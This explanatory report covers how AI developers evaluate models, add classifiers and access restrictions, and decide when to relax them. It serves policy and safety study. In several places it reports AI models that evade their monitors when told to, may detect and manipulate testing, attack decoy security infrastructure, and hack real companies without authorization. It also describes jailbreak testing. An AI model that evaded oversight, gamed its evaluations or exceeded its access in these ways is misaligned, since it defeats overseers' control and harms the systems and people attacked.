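# When to lift restrictions on an AI system after pre-deployment evaluation and mitigation

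## Evaluation, mitigation, restriction and supervision explained

Developers of advanced AI systems often release them under restrictions. A company may reserve a system's most powerful functions for vetted users, prohibit certain uses, or require a person to approve the system's actions. It tests the system before release, fixes the faults it finds, and monitors the system in use. Someone must eventually decide whether to lift the restrictions. Lifting them too early exposes people to the harm they were preventing, while keeping them too long withholds a useful tool, sometimes from the very people who defend against that harm. The usual reason for lifting them is that the system passed its tests, but the strength of that reason depends on what the tests covered and what has changed since.

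### The four terms

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI system's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before its developer releases it or expands access to it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its new model Astra could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that requires turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have encountered those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. While working through that set, Astra found and used two more flaws that the software's maintainers hadn't known about.

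Few tests measure a risk directly. The ideal experiment for biological weapons, which nobody can run, would give novices a model and basic equipment, tell them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes substitutes that range from laboratory work on harmless stand-ins to plain questions about biology. The questions are informative mainly when a model fails them, because such a model is unlikely to be much use to a weapon builder. Passing doesn't show that a model would be useful. Anthropic (2026) reported that its Claude models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly from those tests that the risk is low, and it can't argue from them that the risk is high. A safe result is an outcome that evaluators take to show that a stated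 risk is acceptably low.

Mitigation is any change a developer makes, in the model or around it, to reduce a risk it has found. Mitigations that keep working during use are called safeguards. Removing hazardous material from the training data is a mitigation but not a safeguard, because nothing has to keep operating afterwards. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, then tested it on a collection of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one request in twelve still got through, so OpenAI also relies on other safeguards: classifiers (separate, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests or outputs and block or reroute them) and account monitoring. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which unblock a whole class of harmful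 behaviour at once.

A deployment restriction limits who may use a system, for what, where, with which functions or under whose supervision. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and then to members of Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work. Lifting a restriction means removing it for everyone it covered. Extending access from the testers to Daybreak Blue members only narrows the restriction, because ordinary users still lack access. A developer can also waive a restriction for particular users. In an October 2024 plan that remains on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) proposed to adjust safeguards for partners after checking how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their purpose was. A safeguard can also act as a restriction. For example, a classifier that blocks a whole field of questions limits what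 people can do with the system, so exempting a trusted laboratory from it is a waiver.

Supervised use is real use in which people or monitoring systems check the AI system's outputs or actions and can step in. With Astra, classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its authority. If they flag an action in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review it before the work continues. If they flag one while another company's software is using the model directly, the task stops. Supervision limits harm and produces a record of how the system behaves outside testing, which a developer may later cite to justify relaxing the restriction.

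### The usual order of a release

A cautious release usually follows this order: evaluate, mitigate, evaluate again, release under restrictions, supervise, and widen access. Astra's release took about a month. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out its highest level of hacking ability in Astra and had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and tested again, including with jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra did reach the highest level and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, with the advanced functions withheld and the monitors running.

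In practice, these stages overlap and can repeat. OpenAI was already monitoring Astra during training and testing. The search for new jailbreaks continues after release, and finding one can send the developer back to the mitigation stage.

Evaluations before and after mitigation measure different risks. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company first assesses inherent risk, the risk a model would pose without mitigations, and then residual risk, the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place. OpenAI used to rerun the original tests on the mitigated model, but dropped the practice as flawed in the current edition of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model that has learned to refuse will score badly on a test of dangerous skill because it refuses, and the low score doesn't show what someone who got past the refusals could obtain. OpenAI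 now measures skill on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and assesses each safeguard separately.

### Model and system, ability and disposition

That practice depends on distinguishing the model from the system. The model is the trained network, and the system is the model together with its instructions, tools and safeguards. The same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. For example, before Astra's release, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later ran tests and concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

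A safe result therefore holds only for the configuration that was tested. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer's classifiers and account checks no longer apply, and users can train the model to stop refusing requests. According to OpenAI, changes that can make an earlier evaluation outdated include releasing the parameters, letting customers retrain the model and adding significant features.

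ExploitBench measured ability, which is what a model can do, but not disposition, which is what it tends to do. To measure disposition, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face break-in and added decoys that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the decoys in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, although it was the more capable attacker of the two.

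Evidence about ability and evidence about disposition can mislead in different ways. OpenAI treats any single measurement of ability as a lower bound, since better prompts, tools or further training may bring out more. A disposition test samples behaviour only in situations the testers thought of, and its result applies outside testing only if the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it. In the current July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic declines to give guarantees on this point, saying that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. The distinction also affects which restrictions a result is relevant to. Astra's restraint around the decoys is reassuring about what it might do unprompted, but much less reassuring about what might happen if a criminal asks it for an attack, because that danger comes from its ability and only the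 safeguards protect against it.

### If-then commitments

Most large developers use if-then commitments to decide when to add safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave the standard form in his Carnegie Endowment paper: if a model has ability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or development until they are. In his main example, X is the ability to advise a would-be attacker well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting that advice, and must store the parameters where terrorists are very unlikely to reach them. Because tests are imprecise, developers can leave a buffer by acting when a model nears the threshold. Part of the appeal of these commitments is political, because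 people who disagree about whether such models will arrive soon, or at all, can accept the same commitment, which requires little more than some testing until one does.

Under OpenAI's version, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. Anthropic's rule was once similarly strict. The edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the stricter safeguards were already in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy required the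 company to pause if it could not meet the requirements in time. Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment to pause in February 2026, reasoning that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Thresholds have turned out to be blurry. Anthropic found that models would clearly approach one without clearly passing it, and in such cases it added the safeguards as a precaution, as it did for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI applied the same reasoning in its August announcement about Astra, where "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger the stricter controls. Developers therefore often add safeguards because they cannot show that a danger is absent.

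These policies give much less guidance on when to end safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies and identifies nine shared elements. Nine of the companies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but conditions for ending safeguards are not among the shared elements.

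The leading companies' current policies support this. For the more common kind of chemical and biological risk, Anthropic promises to keep its protections equally or more robust over time and to report changes, but it gives no rule for removing them. It has instead relaxed requirements by amending the policy. In October 2024, for example, it changed the policy so that a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help would trigger further testing rather than stricter safeguards. Google may raise the score that triggers an alert if a model proves to be far from the dangerous level. It also considers other companies' models when judging whether a release is acceptable, because one more model adds little risk if equally capable ones are already available with few mitigations.

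Only OpenAI has an explicit rule for lowering safeguards, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework containing it remains the foundation of its approach. The rule applies when another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if it rigorously confirms the facts, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announces the change, and stays more protective than the other developer. Under this rule, a long run of clean tests or uneventful supervised use is not grounds for lowering safeguards.

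Access does widen. OpenAI lists gradual release to larger groups, with careful monitoring for abuse, among its possible safeguards, but it does not specify in advance how long a group must go without incident before the next one gets access. These policies were probably written with steadily more capable models in mind, for which the next step is always stricter. A developer who wants to lift a restriction therefore has to make the case without a rule to follow.

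### The argument for lifting a restriction

That case has six premises, and each can fail for its own reason.

1. The result concerns the risk that the restriction guards against. A model can do well on a test of whether it stays within its authority and still give a determined attacker a great deal of help.
2. The tests were numerous enough and resembled real use. A small set of tests can easily miss a rare failure, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.
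3. The mitigation removed the hazard or holds it back. A repair may block only the prompts that testers happened to try, while the dangerous ability stays in the network.
4. Supervised use has confirmed the result. A quiet record may mean only that the monitors missed something, and in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) the company disclosed that Astra, when told to evade its monitors, sometimes could.
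5. Neither the system nor its surroundings have changed since. Drift, which is change over time that makes an earlier evaluation less informative, can go unnoticed unless the developer has named re-evaluation triggers, events after which the old result no longer counts until someone renews it.
6. A mistake could be noticed and reversed at a bearable cost. A company can reimpose limits on a service that it runs itself, but it cannot recall an open-weight model.

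Therefore the restriction can be lifted. If one of the premises is false, the system may still be safe, but the argument is no longer a reason to think so, and the developer may have to narrow the restriction or waive it for some users instead of lifting it.

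## What changes when a restriction is lifted

When a developer announces wider access, it may have lifted a restriction, narrowed it, waived it or replaced it with another, and readers can rarely tell which from the headline. In June 2026, Anthropic released to the public a type of model that it had shared only with selected organisations since April. Anyone could now use the model for ordinary work, but a filter blocked the abilities that had led Anthropic to limit access in the first place. To see what changed, readers need to know what the old restriction limited and whom it covered.

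### Six kinds of restriction

A restriction on users decides who gets access. Only about 50 organisations received Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April. A restriction on uses rules out certain tasks. Anyone may ask Claude Fable 5.1, a public model from September, to look for flaws in software, but not to write code that exploits them. A restriction on functions limits the features through which people work with a model. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, new accounts on its programming interface can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning, because people had used that feature to copy the model's abilities.

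Restrictions can also depend on place. Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, was available at launch only to organisations in the United States. A restriction on autonomy limits what a system may do without a person's approval, as when OpenAI's monitors pause one of Astra's actions until the user reviews it. A filter's strictness determines how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it.

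Replacing a restriction means removing it and imposing a different one against the same danger. The table gives an example of each change for each kind of restriction.

| Restriction on | Lifting | Narrowing | Waiving | Replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone may sign up | A further profession qualifies | One applicant outside the rule gets in | Anyone may sign up, but a filter blocks risky requests |
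| Uses | Everyone may do the task | Everyone may do the safer part of it | Vetted people may do it | Everyone may do it, but the developer keeps records |
| Functions | Every account gets the feature | Every account gets a limited form | Chosen accounts get the full feature | Every account gets it, with a person checking the results |
| Places | The service opens worldwide | More countries join | One foreign partner gets in | The service opens worldwide to people who prove their identity |
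| Autonomy | The system acts without approval | Only risky actions need approval | One trusted team may skip approval | A monitor stops suspicious actions instead |
| Filter strictness | The filter goes | The filter blocks fewer harmless requests | Vetted people get a looser filter | The developer reviews accounts afterwards instead |

For restrictions on users, narrowing and waiving are similar, since both let more people in. They differ in whether the developer changes the rule about who qualifies or makes an exception to it. Replacement is harder to judge because the new restriction may hardly relax anything. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic planned to quietly worsen the model's answers to people who seemed to be developing rival language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the outcry that followed and Anthropic's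 retreat the next evening. Such requests would now go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so people doing that work would still get weaker help but could tell when it happened.

### The condition set in April

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview generally, citing the model's large jump in ability. In one experiment, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. The company therefore gave the model to defenders through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

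According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. It hoped to offer models of that class to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It would first try new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk.

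Testing the filter on a weaker model first is sensible because a failure there does less damage, and the developer still learns how people got around it. But attackers work harder on a filter when it protects a more capable model, and Anthropic expected Mythos-level abilities to attract motivated adversaries. A few months without problems on a weaker model would be weak evidence that the filter could withstand them.

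The trial probably began with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a guide for security professionals, lists Opus 4.7 among the models that the access programme covered before October. Later, testers at 10a Labs tried for 20 hours to make ransomware with Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards and failed, according to SC Media. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described its classifiers as an extension of earlier work and published a comparison of the models' resistance to jailbreaks. It did not report how many real attacks the filters on the Opus models had missed, which is the most useful thing a trial could have revealed.

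On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, could join the project once they met its security requirements. This eased the restriction on who had access. Anthropic also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later, it released Fable 5 to everyone, saying that its safeguards were now robust enough.

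Anthropic did not explain what had changed in that week. It may have met the condition it set in April, which concerned dangerous outputs, by accepting a filter that would also block a great many harmless requests. On June 2 it had described the challenge as making the safeguards both strong and precise. The filter it launched was strong at the expense of precision, and Anthropic admitted that this was stricter than ideal.

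### What the June release exchanged

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both launched on June 9, are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic's early figures put such fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview, with the hacking safeguards removed. (US export controls interrupted access to both from June 12 to July 1.)

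The June release came close to fully lifting the restriction for people who wanted help with ordinary programming or financial analysis. They had been shut out of Mythos-class models and could now use one for nearly everything. A security researcher outside Project Glasswing gained far less. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, because Opus 4.8 was answering those requests. For that researcher, Anthropic had replaced a restriction on who could use the model with one on what it could be used for, and dangerous hacking help remained unavailable.

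Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic would "lift some safeguards" for Mythos 5. This was a waiver for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, and it largely continued the access they already had. Although these users had the loosest filter, their supervision became stricter. Anthropic now required 30 days' retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models, including traffic from business customers, so that it could spot new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests.

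In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi argues that critics of the filter were comparing Fable with open access to Mythos, which had never been on offer. The practical alternative was for customers to get Opus for all of their requests instead of 5% of them. This is a good argument that customers gained from the release, but it leaves open whether the filter protects other people as well as the earlier restriction on access did.

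Most of the published evidence concerned the filter. In a test with the fallback switched off, Anthropic found that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody in that test was trying to evade the classifiers. Participants in a public bounty programme made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. An outside partner sent the model harmful requests in single messages, some drawing on 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt.

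Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help, and it scored slightly above Mythos Preview on hacking tests. The danger that had justified limiting access to a closed group in April remained in June, so the case for public access depended on the filter and the monitoring behind it.

### The safety margin

A classifier has access to a request but usually not to the reason for it, so Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four classes. Prohibited uses, such as making ransomware or sabotaging a power system, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses include developing exploits and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find, tend to help defenders more. Benign uses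 include fixing known flaws and reading security logs.

Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block prohibited and high-risk requests, but they also blocked a large share of low-risk requests and sometimes benign work. The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks as a precaution. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

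Anthropic's classifier blocks some harmless requests out of caution, and this margin limits the harm from both classifier errors and weak jailbreaks. A classifier makes mistakes near its boundary, and if the boundary lies well inside harmless territory, most of the requests it wrongly lets through are harmless. Similarly, someone who finds a phrasing that gets slightly past the filter may only get an answer to one of these harmless requests. If Anthropic narrows the margin, the same phrasing may unlock work that could really help an attacker.

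A developer can reduce the number of blocked requests in several ways. It can decide that a task is acceptable and permit it, which lifts a restriction on uses. It can keep the same rules but move the blocking boundary closer to the dangerous requests, which narrows the safety margin and lets more dangerous requests through by mistake. Or it can train a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dangerous ones, which benefits customers and need not weaken protection.

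The number of blocked requests doesn't show whether a revised filter still stops the dangerous ones. Suppose customers send 100,000 biology requests, 100 of them dangerous, and a broad filter blocks 20,000, including 99 of the dangerous ones. A revised filter blocks 3,000, which is 85% fewer. Those 3,000 might still include 99 dangerous requests, or only 60. Checking whether protection has held up requires measuring the miss rate, the share of dangerous requests that get through, preferably while skilled people are trying to evade the filter.

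### Looser filters from August to November

Fable 5's margin was widest in biology. It launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Understanding AI found that even "What is protein?" set off the filter. On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. For the update, Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier.

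People could now ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so the restriction on professional biology remained. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate with the update. It also described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, Anthropic applied it to biology-related fallbacks across its products, and in September to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. A fall in fallbacks on harmless requests would be more reassuring, because those are all mistakes.

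In July, Anthropic still aimed to stop Fable from finding software flaws that other widely available models could not find. When it released Fable 5.1 on September 1, it let everyone use the model to look for flaws in source code. Writing exploits, penetration testing and scanning compiled programs for flaws remained blocked. Of all the changes to Fable between June and November, allowing source code searches is the clearest case of a lifted restriction, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked them before.

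Partly as a result, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer hacking-related interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Some of that drop may only have undone an increase caused by a classifier added on July 1, which flagged more harmless coding work. But Anthropic also reported fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's original launch. Interventions fell even though Anthropic had chosen a wider safety margin because of Fable 5.1's greater hacking ability, so their number is a poor measure of the margin.

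For this step, Anthropic tested the safeguards itself, commissioned two outside organisations to test them, and used automated attacks by the testing company Gray Swan. It found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. "Critical" is the highest level on a five-level scale Anthropic drafted in July, so the finding does not rule out a jailbreak one level lower. The tests examined what remained blocked. They did not measure how much the newly permitted search for flaws would help an attacker, and the announcement did not estimate this separately.

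Customer demand helps explain the timing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the changes as a response to a major criticism from developers, and quoted a company founder whose users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Such complaints are good evidence that a filter blocks useful work, but they come from the people it inconveniences and are not evidence about the attacks it stops.

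The September release also loosened the 30-day retention rule. Anthropic was developing a replacement in which a business stores the records on infrastructure it controls and, by default, does any human review itself, while automated monitoring continues. Until the replacement was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no retention. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows the same arrangement still in place after the November release. In the interval, Anthropic lacked the stored records from those customers that it had said it needed to detect attacks spread over many requests.

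Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Hacking-related blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Multiplying the successive reductions puts hacking-related blocks at roughly 16% of their level before September (0.4 × 0.4) and biology blocks at roughly 9% of their level at launch (0.15 × 0.6). Anthropic measured the steps in different ways and on different products, so the true totals could differ a good deal. A developer can relax a filter a long way without lifting the restriction it enforces. After these reductions, Fable still blocked exploit writing, penetration testing and most biology research.

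Anthropic described Fable 5.2's safeguards as being as robust as Fable 5.1's, but the block counts can't confirm that, for the reason already given. Even if the filter misses dangerous requests at the same rate as before, those misses could do more harm because the model behind it is more capable. Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2, which found 89.6% of the flaws in a test of whether a model can rediscover published software flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

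### Waivers for vetted users

While loosening the filter for everyone, Anthropic also expanded exemptions for people who could show that they needed more access. Its access programme for security work had offered a single level, on less capable models. On October 6, Anthropic introduced three tiers and added Mythos to the programme.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
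| Main additional work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Penetration testing and exploit development | High-risk tests of critical infrastructure |
| Applicants | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None set |

Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and some other activities, so even Specialized Access lifts only some restrictions, and it adds others. Approved organisations may work only on their own systems unless they get separate permission to serve customers. Red teams must attest that they use background checks and company-controlled devices, among other measures. Anthropic requires data retention, with some exceptions, and can narrow or withdraw access at any time if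 it sees activity that violates its policies.

The evidence behind a waiver is mostly about the applicant. An individual shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm can offer a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. An applicant for Specialized Access must show that it is authorized to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews the application with the US government. An applicant with a good record of this kind is less likely to misuse the model, but that record isn't evidence that the model would be safe for the public. A developer that later wants to lift the restriction can't rely only on the vetted users' good behavior.

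Defense Access is a borderline case of a waiver. An independent researcher with an ordinary paid account can apply and expect a decision within about two days. As entry requirements fall, a waiver begins to resemble lifting the restriction for everyone, but Anthropic still knows who each user is and can revoke that person's access.

In biology, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program similarly gives approved professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards suited to research, while the other safeguards stay on. By September 1, it had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program offers a less restricted service to institutions it selects based partly on their biosafety and security controls.

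Anthropic shares some of the benefit of Mythos without giving people direct access to the model's full abilities. Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos, scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Claude Enterprise customers can use it without joining the verification programme, because the product restricts what they can do with Mythos.

### Open weights as the hard case

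After an open-weight release, the developer can no longer decide who uses the model, in which country, with which tools, or whether it needs approval to act. The developer also loses its classifiers and account checks. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot reliably detect them. Some people will still use the model through a hosting company that sets rules, but anyone who dislikes those rules can run a copy elsewhere.

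Once a model's weights are public, only the "lifting" column of the first table still applies. The developer can't waive a filter just for vetted researchers, because anyone can run the model without it. Nor can the developer narrow the margin of a classifier it doesn't run. The only remaining restrictions are those that training built into the parameters. Users can train refusals away, but leaving dangerous material out of the original training data may be more durable, because a user who wants the missing knowledge has to supply it.

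An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that Fable and Mythos have the same capabilities but differ in "what our safeguards will allow". If Anthropic published the parameters of Fable 5, it would therefore also be publishing Mythos 5, without the vetting, retained records or bans that apply to Mythos users. Fable 5, which seems restricted enough for general use as a service, would become less restricted than the version reserved for trusted defenders.

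Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. A rival that copied enough of Fable's ability could release the copy without Fable's safeguards, so Anthropic treats attempts to copy the model as a safety risk and sends those requests to Opus. If the copying succeeded, the restrictions on Fable would protect much less, even though they would still be in force.

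An open release also changes which evidence is relevant. The 100,000 attempts to break Fable's filter and the vetting of security firms concern protections that would not apply to a downloaded model. The relevant test is of the model alone, with its refusals removed. On that question, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could give well-resourced attackers significant help, which is a reason to keep the parameters private however well the filter performs.

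## What a safe evaluation result establishes

A developer who reports a safe result may be claiming any of four things: that the system lacks the dangerous ability, that it has the ability but safeguards hold it back, that it has the ability but isn't disposed to use it harmfully, or that it adds little to what people can already get elsewhere. Any of these can be a good reason to release a system, but they support lifting different restrictions, and different discoveries would overturn them. A result can therefore be sound and still have no bearing on the restriction someone wants to lift.

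### Four kinds of safe result

| Claim | Could justify lifting | Could not justify lifting | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability: the system lacks the dangerous ability | Any restriction that exists only because of that ability, even a ban on releasing the parameters | Restrictions against other dangers, such as careless mistakes | Prompts, tools or further training that bring the ability out |
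| Safeguards: the system has the ability, but safeguards hold it back | A limit on who may use the hosted system | The safeguards themselves, or a ban on releasing the parameters | A universal jailbreak, theft of the parameters, or users whom the safeguards miss |
| Disposition: the system has the ability but doesn't tend to use it harmfully | A rule that a person must approve its actions | Limits that guard against malicious users | Harmful actions in real use, or signs that it behaves differently under test |
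| Marginal risk: the system adds little to what is already available | A limit that withholds only what people can get elsewhere | Limits on anything it does better than the alternatives | Stricter safeguards on the alternatives, or a finding that it is more useful than they are |

A claim that a system is unable to cause serious harm supports the widest release because it doesn't depend on a filter or on anyone's good behaviour. Anthropic made this claim for Claude Sonnet 4 and released it with only baseline protections. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte staff graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%, and people using a version of Sonnet 4 without safeguards scored 42%. The second score was 1.7 times the first, well below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as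 its threshold for stricter protections.

Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability rely more on expert judgement for newer models. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, that conclusion rests mainly on exercises run by people, in which the model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance. Outsiders will find this kind of evidence harder to check than a test score.

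Disposition claims matter most for restrictions on autonomy. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible, partly because it did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals. The argument also depended on an inability claim, that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the tests of its behaviour. If a later model is better at deception, the evidence about its disposition will be weaker even if the disposition is no worse.

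The good behaviour had exceptions from the start. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that in some tests of computer use, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. More serious evidence came from outside the intended test environment. In August, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) questioned Anthropic in a letter about three incidents in which its models had hacked real companies without Anthropic's knowledge. In a new risk report that month, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that originates in the model, from very low to low.

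In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the new report, thezvi (2026) points out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that Anthropic noticed only after trouble at OpenAI prompted a review. He also questions whether Anthropic should be reassured by its view that any severe misalignment would probably appear only in particular contexts. One such context could be when the model is confident that nobody is testing it, in which case further tests of the same kind would keep producing safe results.

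The claim about marginal risk requires comparing the system with others. Anthropic assesses the danger its models add to that already posed by other developers' models separately from the danger the whole industry would pose if everyone's models and practices resembled Anthropic's. A developer may add very little to a large risk, so evidence for this claim can show that a restriction does little to protect people without showing that the system is harmless.

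### Why a working safeguard has to stay

In biology, Anthropic could make neither an inability claim nor a marginal-risk claim for Fable 5. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, the company found that the model could give a malicious person significant help not easily available elsewhere. As with hacking, the case for offering it to the public therefore depends on the classifiers.

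Suppose that 100 people ask a model protected by classifiers for dangerous help, and the classifiers block 99 of them. The model and classifiers together may be safe enough, but without the classifiers, the model could answer every request it doesn't refuse by itself. The 99 blocked requests are evidence that the classifiers work. Neither those blocks nor a year without misuse is evidence that the model's answers would have been harmless, because the classifiers may have prevented the misuse.

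A result that depends on safeguards can still justify lifting a different restriction. In June, for instance, the filter gave Anthropic grounds to open a Mythos-class model to the public. Such a result might also justify dropping one of several safeguards, if someone has tested the system without it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described offline monitoring, which examines conversations after the fact, as an important backstop to the classifiers. By February 2026, the company had made this monitoring a lower priority because it hadn't proved actionable enough. This is a reason to doubt that the monitoring helped much, but it doesn't establish that the other safeguards are sufficient.

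Safeguards can also fail without anyone attacking them. Anthropic began using its biological weapons classifiers on released models in May 2025. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports that until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk with Claude and rate it. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Claude without the classifiers and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic later judged that someone seeking a weapon could probably have been hired.

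Anthropic had tested the classifiers thoroughly where they were running. More than 100 people a month took part in its bounty programme, which paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Their attempts tested how hard the classifiers were to beat, but could not reveal that one group of users never encountered them. In February, the company had listed exemptions for one life sciences company and for government users with security clearances, and said all other exemptions covered a few hundred people, a count that can't have included the contractors.

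Anthropic searched the old conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk, but all except 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model. Still, the February result had assumed protection that many users didn't have. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of the document, the company retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

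### When a developer cannot rule danger out

Sometimes tests show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat such a model as though it had crossed the threshold.

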